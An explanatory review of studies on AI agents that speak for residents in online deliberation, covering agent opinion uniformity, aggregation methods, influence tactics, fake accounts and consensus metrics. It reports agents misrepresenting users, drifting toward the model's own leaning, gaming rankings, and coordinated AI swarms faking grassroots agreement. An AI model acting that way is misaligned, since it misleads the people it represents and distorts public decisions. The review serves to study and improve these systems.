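Opinions written from memory were more alike than those written after an interview. The agents hosted elsewhere probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar, so Low and colleagues doubt that one model's habits explain the similarity. They suspect that agents fall back on what a model would typically write about a topic.

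They also argue that differences between the users can't fully explain the gap. But people who send their agent to a particular discussion and sit through an interview probably care more about the topic, and may have more distinctive views. The topics may have differed too, and opinions on a narrow question will be similar whoever writes them. With only 33 opinions in one group, a few unusual users could account for much of the difference. In a better test, the same agents would write two opinions for the same deliberation, one before the interview and one after.

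Even if the difference in similarity were reliable, we could not use it to determine which opinions were faithful. If Amina and Chiara agree, their agents should write similar opinions. Agents that chose positions at random would produce very diverse opinions and represent nobody. Embeddings can also place opposing views close together.

Similarity is more useful as a warning sign. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". 36 people writing for themselves would be very unlikely to do this. Low and colleagues count all but one of the agents as having a substantial memory, but their threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

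Agents with longer memories didn't produce more distinctive opinions either. Across 772 opinions, theirs were slightly more similar to the rest (a correlation of 0.15), perhaps because users with long profiles are more alike. If memory length made little difference, a council couldn't rely on collecting more text about each resident to improve representation.

*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) directly compared people's answers with their agents' answers, a comparison that Habermolt lacks, but it included only 12 people. Fell helped each person build an agent to represent their views on household energy, then gave the person and the agent the same new scenarios. The agents' answers were more uniform and more decisive than the people's. When asked whether they supported a proposal, some people chose "neither", but no agent did. Agreement between people and their agents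 was among the lowest on slowing electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, a subject that the interviews had not covered. In one version of that scenario, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the restriction.

An agent on Habermolt is in a similar position when it joins a discussion on a topic its user has never mentioned. It has instructions to say "I don't have a clear position on this" when its memory gives no clear signal, but it can only do so if it recognises that its memory is inadequate. Low and Duys consider this the main unsolved technical problem.

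Larger studies of simulated groups also find that models are less diverse than the people they are compared with. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reviewed 1,980 discussions among groups of five language models on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. He measured diversity from answers to survey questions, which avoids the problem with embeddings. The model groups started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies, although their discussions were about as respectful and well argued. Most of these models weren't representing anyone, so the figure doesn't apply to agents with a user's memory. But Flechtner's warning about agreement among participants who are already similar does apply to Habermolt. Agents that start out sounding alike will easily agree on a statement, whether or not their users would.

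Having the agents talk to each other, which Low and colleagues suggest exploring, might not help much. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave agents the survey records of real members of a deliberative panel. Before the agents got any information, between 29% and 89% of them chose the "resume" option, compared with 57% of the real panel. The final share choosing "resume" differed by at most nine percentage points between agents that deliberated together and agents that wrote monologues in isolation.

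### Ten ways to produce one statement

Low and colleagues wanted consensus statements that agents would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. They compared ten methods of producing these statements, using the opinions from ten deliberations.

Three of the methods use a single request to a language model, which reads all the opinions and writes one statement. The baseline request is for a position that the majority would endorse. The "be specific" version adds a requirement to specify who should do what by when, and the "strongest position" request is for a view that a large minority or slim majority holds passionately.

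Two methods use the statements and rankings that agents had already produced on the site. One is Habermolt's normal procedure. The other replaces the Schulze method with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each statement's strength from how often it ranks above the others.

In two more methods, a central model writes 15 candidates and the agents rank them. In the last three methods, each agent bases a candidate on its user's opinion, and these three differ in how they choose the winner.

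Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. To score how representative a statement was, each judge read an agent's memory and opinion and chose between that statement and the baseline. Each judge then repeated the comparison with the order reversed, and a verdict counted only if both choices matched. For actionability, a score of 1 meant a pure principle, 2 a direction without specifics, 4 a commitment that a civil servant could turn into a regulation, and 5 a drafted policy.

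| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT | Preferred to baseline: Claude | Actionability: GPT | Actionability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single request, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single request, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's procedure | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley–Terry | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
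| Central model, varied candidates | 0.24 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Central model, strong candidates | 0.14 | 0.23 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own views, ranked | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Agents' own views, most acceptable | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Agents' own views, most disagreeable | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Both judges found Habermolt's procedure the most representative and "be specific" the most actionable. Low and colleagues conclude that being representative conflicts with being actionable. A statement that names a mechanism or a deadline will lose some agents' support, so one that suits every agent has to stay close to what they already share. Low and Duys later compared the process to a popularity contest that produces bland statements.

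### How strong is the evidence for a trade-off?

The GPT and Claude judges gave very different results for the "be specific" method, which matters most to this argument. Low and colleagues write that agents don't recognise the resulting statement as theirs. The GPT judge's result fits that claim, since it preferred the statement to the baseline only 26% of the time. The Claude judge preferred it 87% of the time, close to the 93% for Habermolt's procedure, and rated it almost twice as actionable (2.9 against 1.5). If the Claude judge is right, a designer could gain a lot of detail for very little loss of support. With only ten deliberations, the gap between 87% and 93% could easily be chance.

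The paper's main chart averages the two judges, which puts "be specific" at about 0.57. This average is a poor summary because the trade-off is steep under one judge and barely present under the other. No user rated the statements, so it is unclear which judge is closer to what the users would have said.

Without "be specific", there is little sign of a trade-off between representativeness and actionability. The other nine methods scored 1.7 to 2.3 for actionability with the GPT judge and 1.1 to 1.8 with Claude, and the least representative ones weren't noticeably more actionable. Habermolt's procedure beat the baseline on both measures under both judges, but its statements were still too vague to act on, even though agents were told to rank vague statements low.

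Low and colleagues also worried that, because agents both write and rank the statements, an agent might write to win instead of to represent its user. They tested methods that separated writing from ranking. These did worse, so the researchers concluded that combining the two was not the handicap they had expected.

But the methods also differed in their instructions. On Habermolt, agents have to look for common ground. In the comparison, the central model had to write candidates that appealed to different coalitions or took strong positions, and agents writing from their own users' views had to avoid "bland common ground". Unsurprisingly, statements written to be divisive or distinctive had less support. A fair test would have the central model write 15 attempts at common ground and let the agents rank those.

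Low and colleagues suggest that designers who want both qualities have a model make the winning statement more specific, but nobody would have ranked the new version. "Slower traffic near schools" might win easily, and a rewrite would then add the hours, speed limit and cameras that Amina and Bram disagree about. Habermolt could avoid this problem by entering the rewrite as another candidate for the agents to rank.

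### Hardly anyone corrected their agent

Of the 91 users whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Of all opinions, 18% had changed at some point, but agents may have made some of those changes themselves, since they can update opinions during a heartbeat.

Low and colleagues also looked at 15 complaints in which users explained what their agent had got wrong. Roughly half followed an email that picked out high-risk actions for review, so they don't show how often people complain unprompted. The commonest problems fell into three groups:

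- The agent was too emphatic. One user changed AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure.
- It left out part of the user's view, such as support for a second approach alongside the first.
- It used language that the user found hard to understand.

The agents' instructions may explain the first two. An agent must state a clear claim in its first sentence, give one strong reason, and avoid words such as "however". Low and colleagues wrote these rules to prevent balanced summaries that represent nobody. But Bram opposes a blanket 30 km/h limit and would accept one near schools, which is hard to express under those rules.

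The 15 complaints came from 12 exchanges between a user and an agent. Nine exchanges ended with the user saving a new version, two of them after substantial editing by hand. In the other three, the user gave up. One user who gave up had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union, and the agent's rewrite conceded the point but still argued for a world government.

Most corrections did reach the agent's memory, but updating the memory affects only future opinions. Suppose Bram's agent has wrongly concluded that he opposes every restriction on drivers, and has said so in discussions of parking, cycle lanes and speed limits. If he corrects the opinion on speed limits, the other two stay as they are until he finds and corrects them too. Users have more to correct when their agents do more for them. Low and colleagues propose dividing memory into separate entries and recording which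 opinions each entry influenced, so that a correction could be applied to all of them.

A correction can also mislead the agent. One of Fell's participants opposed cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households, and this was added to the agent's description. In a later scenario involving such tariffs, the agent opposed the proposal, but the participant was neutral.

Habermolt doesn't record whether a user is fixing an error or has changed their mind, and Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. The answer would matter most for deliberations that had already closed, because an error means the result was wrong from the start, while a change of mind might not affect it.

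### Satisfaction, inattention or friction?

The low number of corrections could mean that the agents were accurate or that hardly anyone checked. If agents misrepresented 10% of users and 88% of those users made a correction, about 9% of all users would have made one. The result would be the same if agents misrepresented 88% of users and only 10% of those users made a correction.

Some users were probably satisfied, but people can be satisfied with an inaccurate agent. In Fell's study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, despite the mixed results on new scenarios. Fell suggests this was because they had helped to build their agent and had mostly seen it do well, after a chance to fix its mistakes. He adds that people tend to accept flattering general descriptions as personal ones, and that some participants preferred the agent's answer to their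 own and changed their minds. The trial by Anthis and colleagues gives another reason to be careful with such ratings, since participants who scored higher on a measure of wanting to make a good impression were more satisfied with every process they tried.

Inattention seems at least as likely on Habermolt. Users may not know about most of the deliberations their agent joins, and the weekly email leads with only one action. The outcomes also didn't affect their lives, and the site's lobster theme deliberately makes it look like an internet joke. Low and Duys now say that nobody bothers to check an agent if the deliberation won't change anything, and that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them accurately.

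Friction also played some part, as the three abandoned rewrites show. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) argues that personal agents reduce the work of carrying out a task but leave users much of the work of specifying and checking it. To check an opinion about a street he has never thought about, Bram has to work out what he thinks, which is much of the effort he hoped to avoid by sending an agent.

Better data could separate these explanations:

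- A log of who opened the email and read the opinion would show how many users had a chance to object.
- Habermolt could pay a random sample of users to write their own opinion before seeing their agent's, then rate how well the two matched. Writing first would stop them from simply adopting the agent's view.
- It could give half its users a single button marked "this is wrong". If they reported many more errors than the other half, friction would be an important cause.
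- It could include another person's opinion among those it asks a consenting user to review. If only 20% of users noticed the intruder, the 9% who revised something might stand for around 44% who had something to correct.

The effect of higher stakes would be easier to test on a platform that controls money than on a site whose results bind nobody. House of Stake, the body through which holders of the cryptocurrency NEAR govern its network, is working on such a platform. Its *Stanford OpenLab Research Partnership* describes plans for AI delegates that would increase voter participation and help allocate resources quickly. House of Stake's members would have a financial reason to read what their delegates had done.

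## Can forceful participants or the model itself tilt the result?

House of Stake's members would also have a financial reason to tell their delegates to push harder. Forceful instructions can move a result away from what the participants want, and so can fake participants and the language model's own biases. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

### Naming a shape with strangers

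*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how the share of agents in a group affects what the group agrees on. Groups of 24 played an online game for 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, a tangram. Each player described it in one sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many. The agents all ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

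| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions | Who adapted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | People |

Three agents adopted the people's way of describing the figure. Their group settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", and agreed slightly more than a group without agents. With 8 or 12 agents, neither side fully adopted the other's way of describing it, and agreement fell. With 18, agreement recovered, but the group settled on the agents' kind of description, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group were less happy with the final description.

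The agents had this effect without trying to persuade anyone. Before the first exchange, their descriptions were already far more alike than the people's, because they came from the same model. Suppose eight agents all mention triangles while 16 people each see a different animal. A person then encounters triangles in about one round in three, but any particular animal in only one in 23, so switching to triangles is the quickest way to a better score. The agents also changed their wording less than people did in the early rounds, so most of the convergence came from people changing theirs. Eight agents on a smaller model, which was less consistent from round to round, had much less influence, and similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

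The number of participants implies only one group for each row of the table, so one unusual group could account for a dip or a peak, and the exact thresholds mean little. Chen and colleagues also write, in one of their headline figures, that agents made up 33.3% of a group but contributed 60.7% of its final words. However, their formula already adjusts for the size of each side, so equal influence would be 50%, and each agent contributed roughly one and a half times as much as each person.

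Players had little reason to care whether a shape was called a rabbit or a set of triangles, and they earned money for matching. But Bram has a reason to hold out on the speed limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can change a group's wording than that they can change its position.

### Agents that leave their side

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues ran political debates between a Republican agent, a Democratic agent and a default agent with no assigned politics, and repeatedly asked each to rate its view from 0 to 10. The default agent's ratings showed which way the model itself leaned. When the model leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side gave up much of its position, and when the model didn't lean, both partisans moved towards the middle. The partisans drifted the same way in debates without the default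 agent, so being outnumbered can't explain the shift.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that Republican agents shifted more than Democratic ones. Some models also simulated their assigned roles poorly. DeepSeek-R1's agents expressed similar views whatever their assigned politics, and Gemma's neutral agents sometimes took more extreme positions than the partisan agents.

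In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the model's answer before any discussion was a fairly good guide to the group's final view. Although the agents began with different evidence and positions, the final majority view generally matched the model's direct answer in 65% to 76% of cases. On a two-sided question, a group that ignored the model's leaning would still match it about half the time, and a match is not a fault if the evidence favours that answer.

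Newer models don't necessarily hold their positions better. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gave ten agents firm and opposed stances. Without input from other agents, all of them stayed on their assigned side, which gave a score of 1.00. With that input, the score fell to 0.75 for GPT-4.1, 0.71 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.18 for Claude Opus 5. GPT-4.1 scored highest despite being the oldest of the five, although one of its two camps became more extreme during the discussion. If a town upgraded its model between two consultations, that could change how long Bram's agent holds out, even if the agent's information about Bram stayed the same.

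The best evidence against a strong effect from the model is that Tessler and colleagues found no link between the slant of the Habermas Machine's statements and the way people's opinions moved. They summarize this as the shifts being "not attributable to biases in the AI". That is a little stronger than a null result allows, since the test could have missed a small effect.

The two sets of findings are compatible. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people wrote the opinions and critiques and ranked the final drafts, so a draft that reflected the model's leaning could win only through the rankings of five people who knew their own views. When agents take over these tasks, one model may write the opinions, draft the statement and rank it. The Habermas Machine result is also about people's opinions, not the slant of the winning text. That text could still be slanted, because if every draft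 leans the same way, participants can at best choose the one that leans least.

How people react may depend on the role they think the AI has. In the tangram game, people were generally less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI, by about half a point on a five-point scale, although this reversed in the group with 18 agents. Cohen and Kugelberg worried that people trust an AI mediator too much. People could distrust an AI partner but trust an AI mediator because the mediator is presented as neutral. Labelling AI-written contributions would let people decide how cautious to be, but they might also discount a resident who used a chatbot because she writes poorly in the local language.

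An organiser could run the agents on several models so that they don't all have the same leanings. This helps only to the extent that the models' leanings differ, and some models argue more effectively than others. A simpler precaution is to ask the model for its own answer before anyone contributes, publish it, and compare it with the consensus. A close match wouldn't prove bias, but it would be a good reason to run the process again on another model.

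### What gives an agent more influence

People's instructions to their agents matter too. Before their trial with human participants, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations on the same budget task, each with five agents speaking for invented people. They randomly varied how long each agent's messages were, how cooperative it was, whether it argued from logic or emotion, whether it stated the person's preferred percentages, when it spoke, and which model it ran on.

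The researchers measured a person's influence by how close the group's final budget came to the one that person wanted. For example, if a town is dividing its road safety money and Amina's agent speaks for her, her influence is greater the closer the final budget is to the one she wanted.

| Priority | Amina wants | Group decides | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings | 50% | 30% | 20 |
| Speed cameras | 30% | 30% | 0 |
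| Cycle lanes | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Road repairs | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 40. Half of that, 20% of the money, would have to move to give Amina exactly what she wants, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80 percentage points. If her agent gets another five points moved from road repairs to crossings, the similarity rises to 85.

Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated percentages or spoke later. Arguing from logic instead of emotion made no detectable difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal. Claude Opus 5's result is surprising because it gave up its assigned stances so readily in the other study, but the tasks were very different, and these agents had a whole interview to argue from.

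Anthis and colleagues report the size of each effect for a second run of 6,000 deliberations, which used only Google's Gemini models. The first two figures here assume that the reported effect per ten words or per point of cooperativeness is constant across the whole range.

| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most | 3.1 |
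| States the person's percentages | 2.5 |
| States exaggerated percentages | 2.1 |
| Speaks last instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

These gains are small in absolute terms but substantial compared with the benefit of having an agent at all. In the same run, the final budget's average similarity to a person's wishes was 75.0 if their agent took part and 68.8 if they had no agent in the group. Representation therefore added 6.2 points, and long messages alone added more than half that much.

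The Policy Writer, which turned each discussion into percentages, may have treated more text in favour of crossings as more support for them. Stating a number is more defensible than writing at length, because the Policy Writer then doesn't have to guess it, and the budget might suit everyone better if all participants did so. Writing at length gives no advantage once everyone writes 100 words, and it makes the discussion longer.

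Agents did not gain influence by exaggerating. The researchers told some agents to wait for the group's first draft and then overstate what their person wanted. If the person wanted 60% for a priority and the draft gave it 40%, the agent should demand 100%. In the main experiment, these agents had less influence than those that gave the true figures, and in the Gemini run the two did about equally well. Waiting may have reduced the exaggerators' influence, because they offered no numbers in the first round.

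In the later human trial, 80% of participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Some remedies would be simple to implement. The agents in the simulations spoke in the same order throughout, so the same agent had the last word in every round. Randomizing the order each round would spread that advantage among them. Anthis and colleagues also suggest a speaking budget, such as ten turns that an agent can use at any point, but nobody has tested its effect on the outcome.

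A word limit would remove the reward for length, but Bram's position, with its exceptions for evenings and school holidays, takes more words to explain than "30 everywhere". A platform could also make every agent equally cooperative, but then Bram couldn't ask for a stubborn agent on the one question that affects his income. Anthis and colleagues accept that people with strong and detailed views may reasonably want one.

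Publishing the platform's prompts would let residents see which behaviour the platform encourages, but it would also show manipulators what to exploit. Publishing residents' instructions to their agents could give away their bargaining positions. Bram, for example, may have told his agent that he would settle for a school zone. A council could reasonably publish the platform's prompts and keep residents' instructions private.

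### When exaggeration pays

An organiser could avoid rewarding rhetoric by asking each resident for a number and applying a fixed rule, but some rules reward exaggeration. Suppose the town asks each resident for their ideal speed limit and adopts the average. If Amina wants 30, Chiara 34 and Bram 50, honest answers give 38.

If Bram answers 86 instead, the average is (30 + 34 + 86) / 3 = 50, the limit he wants. If the town refused answers outside a range of 10 to 60, Bram would answer 60 and raise the limit to 41.3. Amina could then answer 10 and lower it to 34.7. The result depends on who is willing to exaggerate, and Chiara has to accept it even though she answered honestly.

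Using the median, or middle answer, removes the incentive to exaggerate. The honest answers 30, 34 and 50 have a median of 34, and it stays at 34 whether Bram says 50 or 86. He can change it only by answering below 34, which would move the limit further from what he wants. Amina can change it only by answering above 34, which would move the limit further from her ideal of 30. Chiara already has her ideal. This assumes that everyone prefers a limit closer to their own ideal, which is reasonable for speeds.

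The median doesn't depend on how far away Bram is, so he has no more effect at 50 than he would at 35. But it works this well only when the options lie on a line. Suppose three residents each want the whole road safety budget for a different priority. For every priority, the answers are 100%, 0% and 0%, so the median is zero and the town spends nothing. Scaling the medians up to total 100% wouldn't help here, and in other cases it could give people a reason to exaggerate again. Written statements about speed limits don't lie on a line either.

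The Habermas Machine uses participants' rankings instead of numerical ratings. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a rule that adds up the strength of people's preferences may be easier to manipulate by dramatically overstating them. Participants can't overstate the strength of a preference in a ranking, but they can still sometimes gain by ranking the options dishonestly.

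In the earlier election with nine residents, three of them could have gained by misreporting their preferences. They ranked Schools first, Crossings second and Everywhere last, and Everywhere won. If they had ranked Crossings above Schools, Crossings would have beaten both Everywhere and Schools by 5 votes to 4 and won under the Schulze method, giving them their second choice instead of their last.

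They would need a good idea of how the other six will vote. People filling in a private ballot seldom have that, but an agent that can read everyone's opinions and predict their rankings might. Tessler and colleagues say that fair deliberation with their machine depends on participants being willing to contribute in good faith. Keeping rankings secret until the vote closes would make such schemes harder but also stop people from learning where others stand.

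### Telling an agent only part of the story

People can also affect the result by how much they tell their agents. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this with game theory, for two people whose agents' positions are averaged. The less a person reveals, the more the agent falls back on the model's default:

agent's position = λ × person's true position + (1 − λ) × default

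Here λ runs from 0, when the person reveals nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. Each person weighs the effort of revealing more against the squared distance between the result and what they want.

If the model's default is 40 km/h, Amina wants 30, Bram wants 50, and both reveal enough for λ = 0.5, their agents argue for 35 and 45. The average is 40, the same as if they had spoken for themselves, because Amina and Bram are on opposite sides of the default and their agents' errors cancel. If another courier who wants 60 takes Amina's place, the agents argue for 45 and 50. The average is then 47.5, although the couriers would have agreed on 55 in person, because both are above the default and the errors add up.

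People also put more effort into informing their agents when they disagree, because each has to stop the other from pulling the result away. People on the same side of the default tend to rely on each other, and someone close enough to it needn't reveal anything. A resident near the default can even get a better result through an agent than by taking part directly, because the other person's incompletely informed agent moves the result their way. A consultation may therefore need more thorough interviews when most residents lean the same way than when they are bitterly divided.

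Chen, Huang and Luo also find that nobody reveals everything, but only because they assume that doing so has an infinite cost. Their model lets people withhold information but not lie. If we allow lying in the example, a weak agent can encourage it. Bram wants 50, but with λ = 0.5 his agent argues for 45. If he tells it he wants 60, it argues for 50. A resident who knows that agents moderate strong views therefore has a reason to overstate his own, so that his agent argues for what he actually wants.

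### Residents who don't exist

Open platforms let people join with little proof of who they are, so one determined person can take part under many accounts. A language model can also write hundreds of comments with different wording, which a filter for identical text won't catch.

Rules that protect minorities can give fake accounts more power than a simple count would. Suppose a Polis conversation has two groups of 500 real residents, and 80% of each agree with a statement. The statement's score is (401/502)², or 0.64. Someone then adds 60 fake accounts that vote alike and disagree with the statement. Overall support falls only from 80% to 75%. But if the software treats them as a third group, it multiplies the score by 1/62, which lowers it to 0.01.

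An attacker who wants a statement to win can use accounts that pose as its opponents. Suppose four people in a group of 20 couriers support a 30 km/h limit everywhere. The attacker adds 20 accounts that support this statement but vote like couriers on everything else. The group's factor in the score rises from 5/22 (0.23) to 25/42 (0.60). Community Notes could have the same weakness, since it relies on ratings from people who usually disagree.

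Proportional methods are harder to distort, but they still give fake participants a share of the result. If 25 fake participants join 100 real ones in a process that produces five statements, they make up a fifth of the group, which is just enough to entitle them to one statement.

Chen, Liu and colleagues connect their tangram results to a warning by Schroeder and colleagues (2026) about malicious AI swarms, whose agents coordinate to create the appearance of grassroots agreement. The agents in the tangram game had no instructions to coordinate, but they still led the group when there were enough of them. Honest and dishonest participation are therefore harder to tell apart. On Habermolt, many agents' opinions opened with the same words, so a filter for suspiciously similar text would have removed real users.

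Identity checks address fake participants more directly. A council could require a municipal login, or post a single-use code to each household. Residents without documents or a fixed address would find it harder to join, and others might be less frank about the council if it knew who they were. An independent body could check identities and pass only anonymous tokens to the council, at some expense. The council could also admit only a randomly invited sample, but then the platform would no longer be open to everyone.

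Identity checks can't stop real people from coordinating, and often they shouldn't. A parents' association that asks its 200 members to vote for lower speeds is taking part in ordinary politics. But agents make it easier to coordinate in more questionable ways. Bram could offer to set up agents for ten neighbours who have no interest in the speed limit. All ten agents would pass the check and argue for couriers without their owners ever visiting the site. Requiring each owner to log in and confirm the final vote would make this harder, but it would also discard the votes of people who delegated in good faith and forgot to confirm.

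## How can we tell whether a consensus reflects what participants want?

Suppose every account on the town's platform belongs to a real resident, and 85% of them endorse the winning statement on speed limits. The council would still have trouble checking the statement against what each resident wanted, because some had no settled view until someone asked, and others would rather not state theirs in public.

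### Views that form while people answer

People often construct their preferences while answering a question instead of reporting ones they already have, as Slovic argued in *The construction of preference* (1995). Part of the evidence is a pattern called preference reversal. Many people choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize. But when they set a selling price for each bet, many of the same people price the second one higher. Choosing and pricing both show which bet someone values more, so a person with a fixed preference would favor the same bet each time. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on how people are asked.

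Consensus systems also collect preferences in different ways. Chiara might rate the school zone above the town-wide limit because she can picture it more easily, but pick the town-wide limit when she has to choose one. A system that collects ratings could therefore select a different statement from one that collects rankings, even for the same residents, and neither result would be a mistake.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that survey answers are unstable because most people hold conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose Chiara could think of ten points about the speed limit, six in favour and four against. If she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she will support the limit 60% of the time, and two of her answers a month apart will match only 52% of the time. If she thinks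 of three points and goes with the majority, she will support it 67% of the time. Asking her about child safety just beforehand would probably raise that figure. The best prediction for Chiara is therefore a probability, because a definite "for" would overstate how settled she is.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later wrote that his book on public opinion had understated the force of opinions that political elites can't easily shape and that people may be unable to articulate in a survey. Bram might give a different answer about 30 km/h every month but never waver on protecting his income. If so, his unstable answers mean only that the question didn't capture the view he does hold.

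Some people hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Bram may tell a room full of parents that he supports the school zone because he doesn't want to seem callous. Private ratings remove the pressure from neighbours, but a council tenant may still hesitate to answer candidly when the council is asking.

A list experiment can estimate how many people are hiding a view. Half of the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus "I oppose any lower speed limit near schools". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% hold the sensitive view. If only 10% admit to it when asked directly, the other 20% are probably hiding it. The method is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points if each half has 500 people and the answers have a typical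 spread (a standard deviation of 1).

### Before, after or much later?

Sincere residents can still change their minds, so the council has to decide which of their views counts.

One reason to use the view people held beforehand is that the system did not help form it. That view is also the natural standard for an agent whose job is to pass on what its user thinks. But if the town used it, it would be relying on Bram's mistaken estimate of how long the lower limit would delay him.

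People's views after deliberation include what they have learned, which is a large part of the reason for deliberating. But the mediator helped form those views. If it talked everyone into accepting its first draft, the draft would match their later views perfectly.

A survey several weeks after the deliberation can check whether participants still hold the view they endorsed. If they do, a persuasive draft or a wish to please the group is less likely to explain it. But by then they have also forgotten some of the arguments and heard new ones elsewhere. The survey is only a rough substitute for knowing what participants would think after unlimited reflection, which nobody can observe.

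The Deliberative Reason Index assesses the later view without judging its content. It compares participants in pairs to measure how well their preferences fit their reasons. If Amina and Chiara agree closely on the considerations, they should agree about as closely on the policies, and the index rises as this becomes true across the group. Flechtner uses a rise of 0.099 as the reference for human deliberation. Groups of language models given detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained about 0.029 overall. Their largest gain, about 0.24, was on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, and the effect was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. So there is less reason to treat the later view as better reasoned when agents deliberate in people's place, especially on moral questions. A rise in the index doesn't prove that people reasoned well, since it could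 also happen because everyone adopted the mediator's way of seeing the issue.

Even with the date fixed, the same voting advice can look poor or fairly good, depending on whether the standard is how people voted or what they said about the issues. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model's advice would have sent 29% of a German sample to the far-right AfD, although just under 15% had voted for it. That is a poor prediction of votes, but people also vote out of habit, for tactical reasons or because they trust a candidate. Following the advice would have given just over 50% of voters a party that better matched their positions on the issues, and just over 12% a worse match.

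The most defensible standard for a mediator is the view people hold afterwards, provided it lasts, while for an agent it is what the user would think after reading the same discussion. Comparing Bram's agent only with his earlier view would penalise it for accepting a correction that he would have accepted too.

### What the usual measures can and can't show

Researchers have used at least eight measures of success, and each can come out high for reasons unrelated to what people want.

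| Measure | What a high score shows | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | People are willing to agree with the text | Vague wording, good writing, politeness |
| Preference between two texts | People like one text more than the other | Length, style, or a weak alternative |
| Reported satisfaction | People liked the process or the result | High or low expectations, pleasant software |
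| Perceived fairness | People felt that the process was fair | A reputation for neutrality, or getting their way |
| Opinion change | People gave different answers afterwards | Inconsistency, social pressure, outside news |
| Text similarity | Two texts share topics and vocabulary | Opposite views in similar words |
| Predicted payoff | A model expects people to like the outcome | The model's errors about such texts |
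| LLM judge's score | A model finds that the text fits the person | A bias towards certain styles, or chance |

Endorsement is the most direct of these measures. Participants endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements more strongly than statements written by human volunteers. But Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why people preferred the statements from their earlier system. Those statements also received more top ratings for quality, and people may have confused quality with agreement. On questions that divided a group, 65.6% of the statements were less divisive than a blunt sentence beginning "We should". The system may have found common ground, but softer wording alone could also have made the statements less divisive.

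An organiser can test whether a consensus reflects what participants want by adding a deliberately empty statement to the ballot. If 88% endorse "Our streets should be safe for everyone" and 85% endorse the winning statement on speed limits, the 85% is weak evidence that participants agree about them.

Counting only each person's rating of their best match also raises scores. In the abortion pilot by Fish and colleagues, people gave their assigned statement an average of 5.31 out of 6, but the average over all ten statements they saw was 2.74. Some of that gap is intended, because a slate with opposing viewpoints should contain statements that any given person dislikes. But if people rated five statements at random from 0 to 6, the average rating would be 3 and each person's highest rating would average about 5.3. The real ratings weren't random, and the requirement to assign 20 people to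 each statement would lower the random figure a little. Still, the 5.31 means little without a comparison, such as the 5.15 for the slate from a simple prompt.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) presented language models differently to different users and found that satisfaction may depend more on what people expected than on what they got. Ratings of fairness and satisfaction can also favour different methods. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), 284 people rated recommendations for groups on a scale from −3 to 3. Recommendations scored highest for fairness (0.82) and consensus (0.81) when a language model chose the aggregation rule, but a fixed rule scored higher for satisfaction (0.70 against 0.68). The gap in satisfaction is trivial, but an organiser who collected all three ratings could report whichever one favoured their own method.

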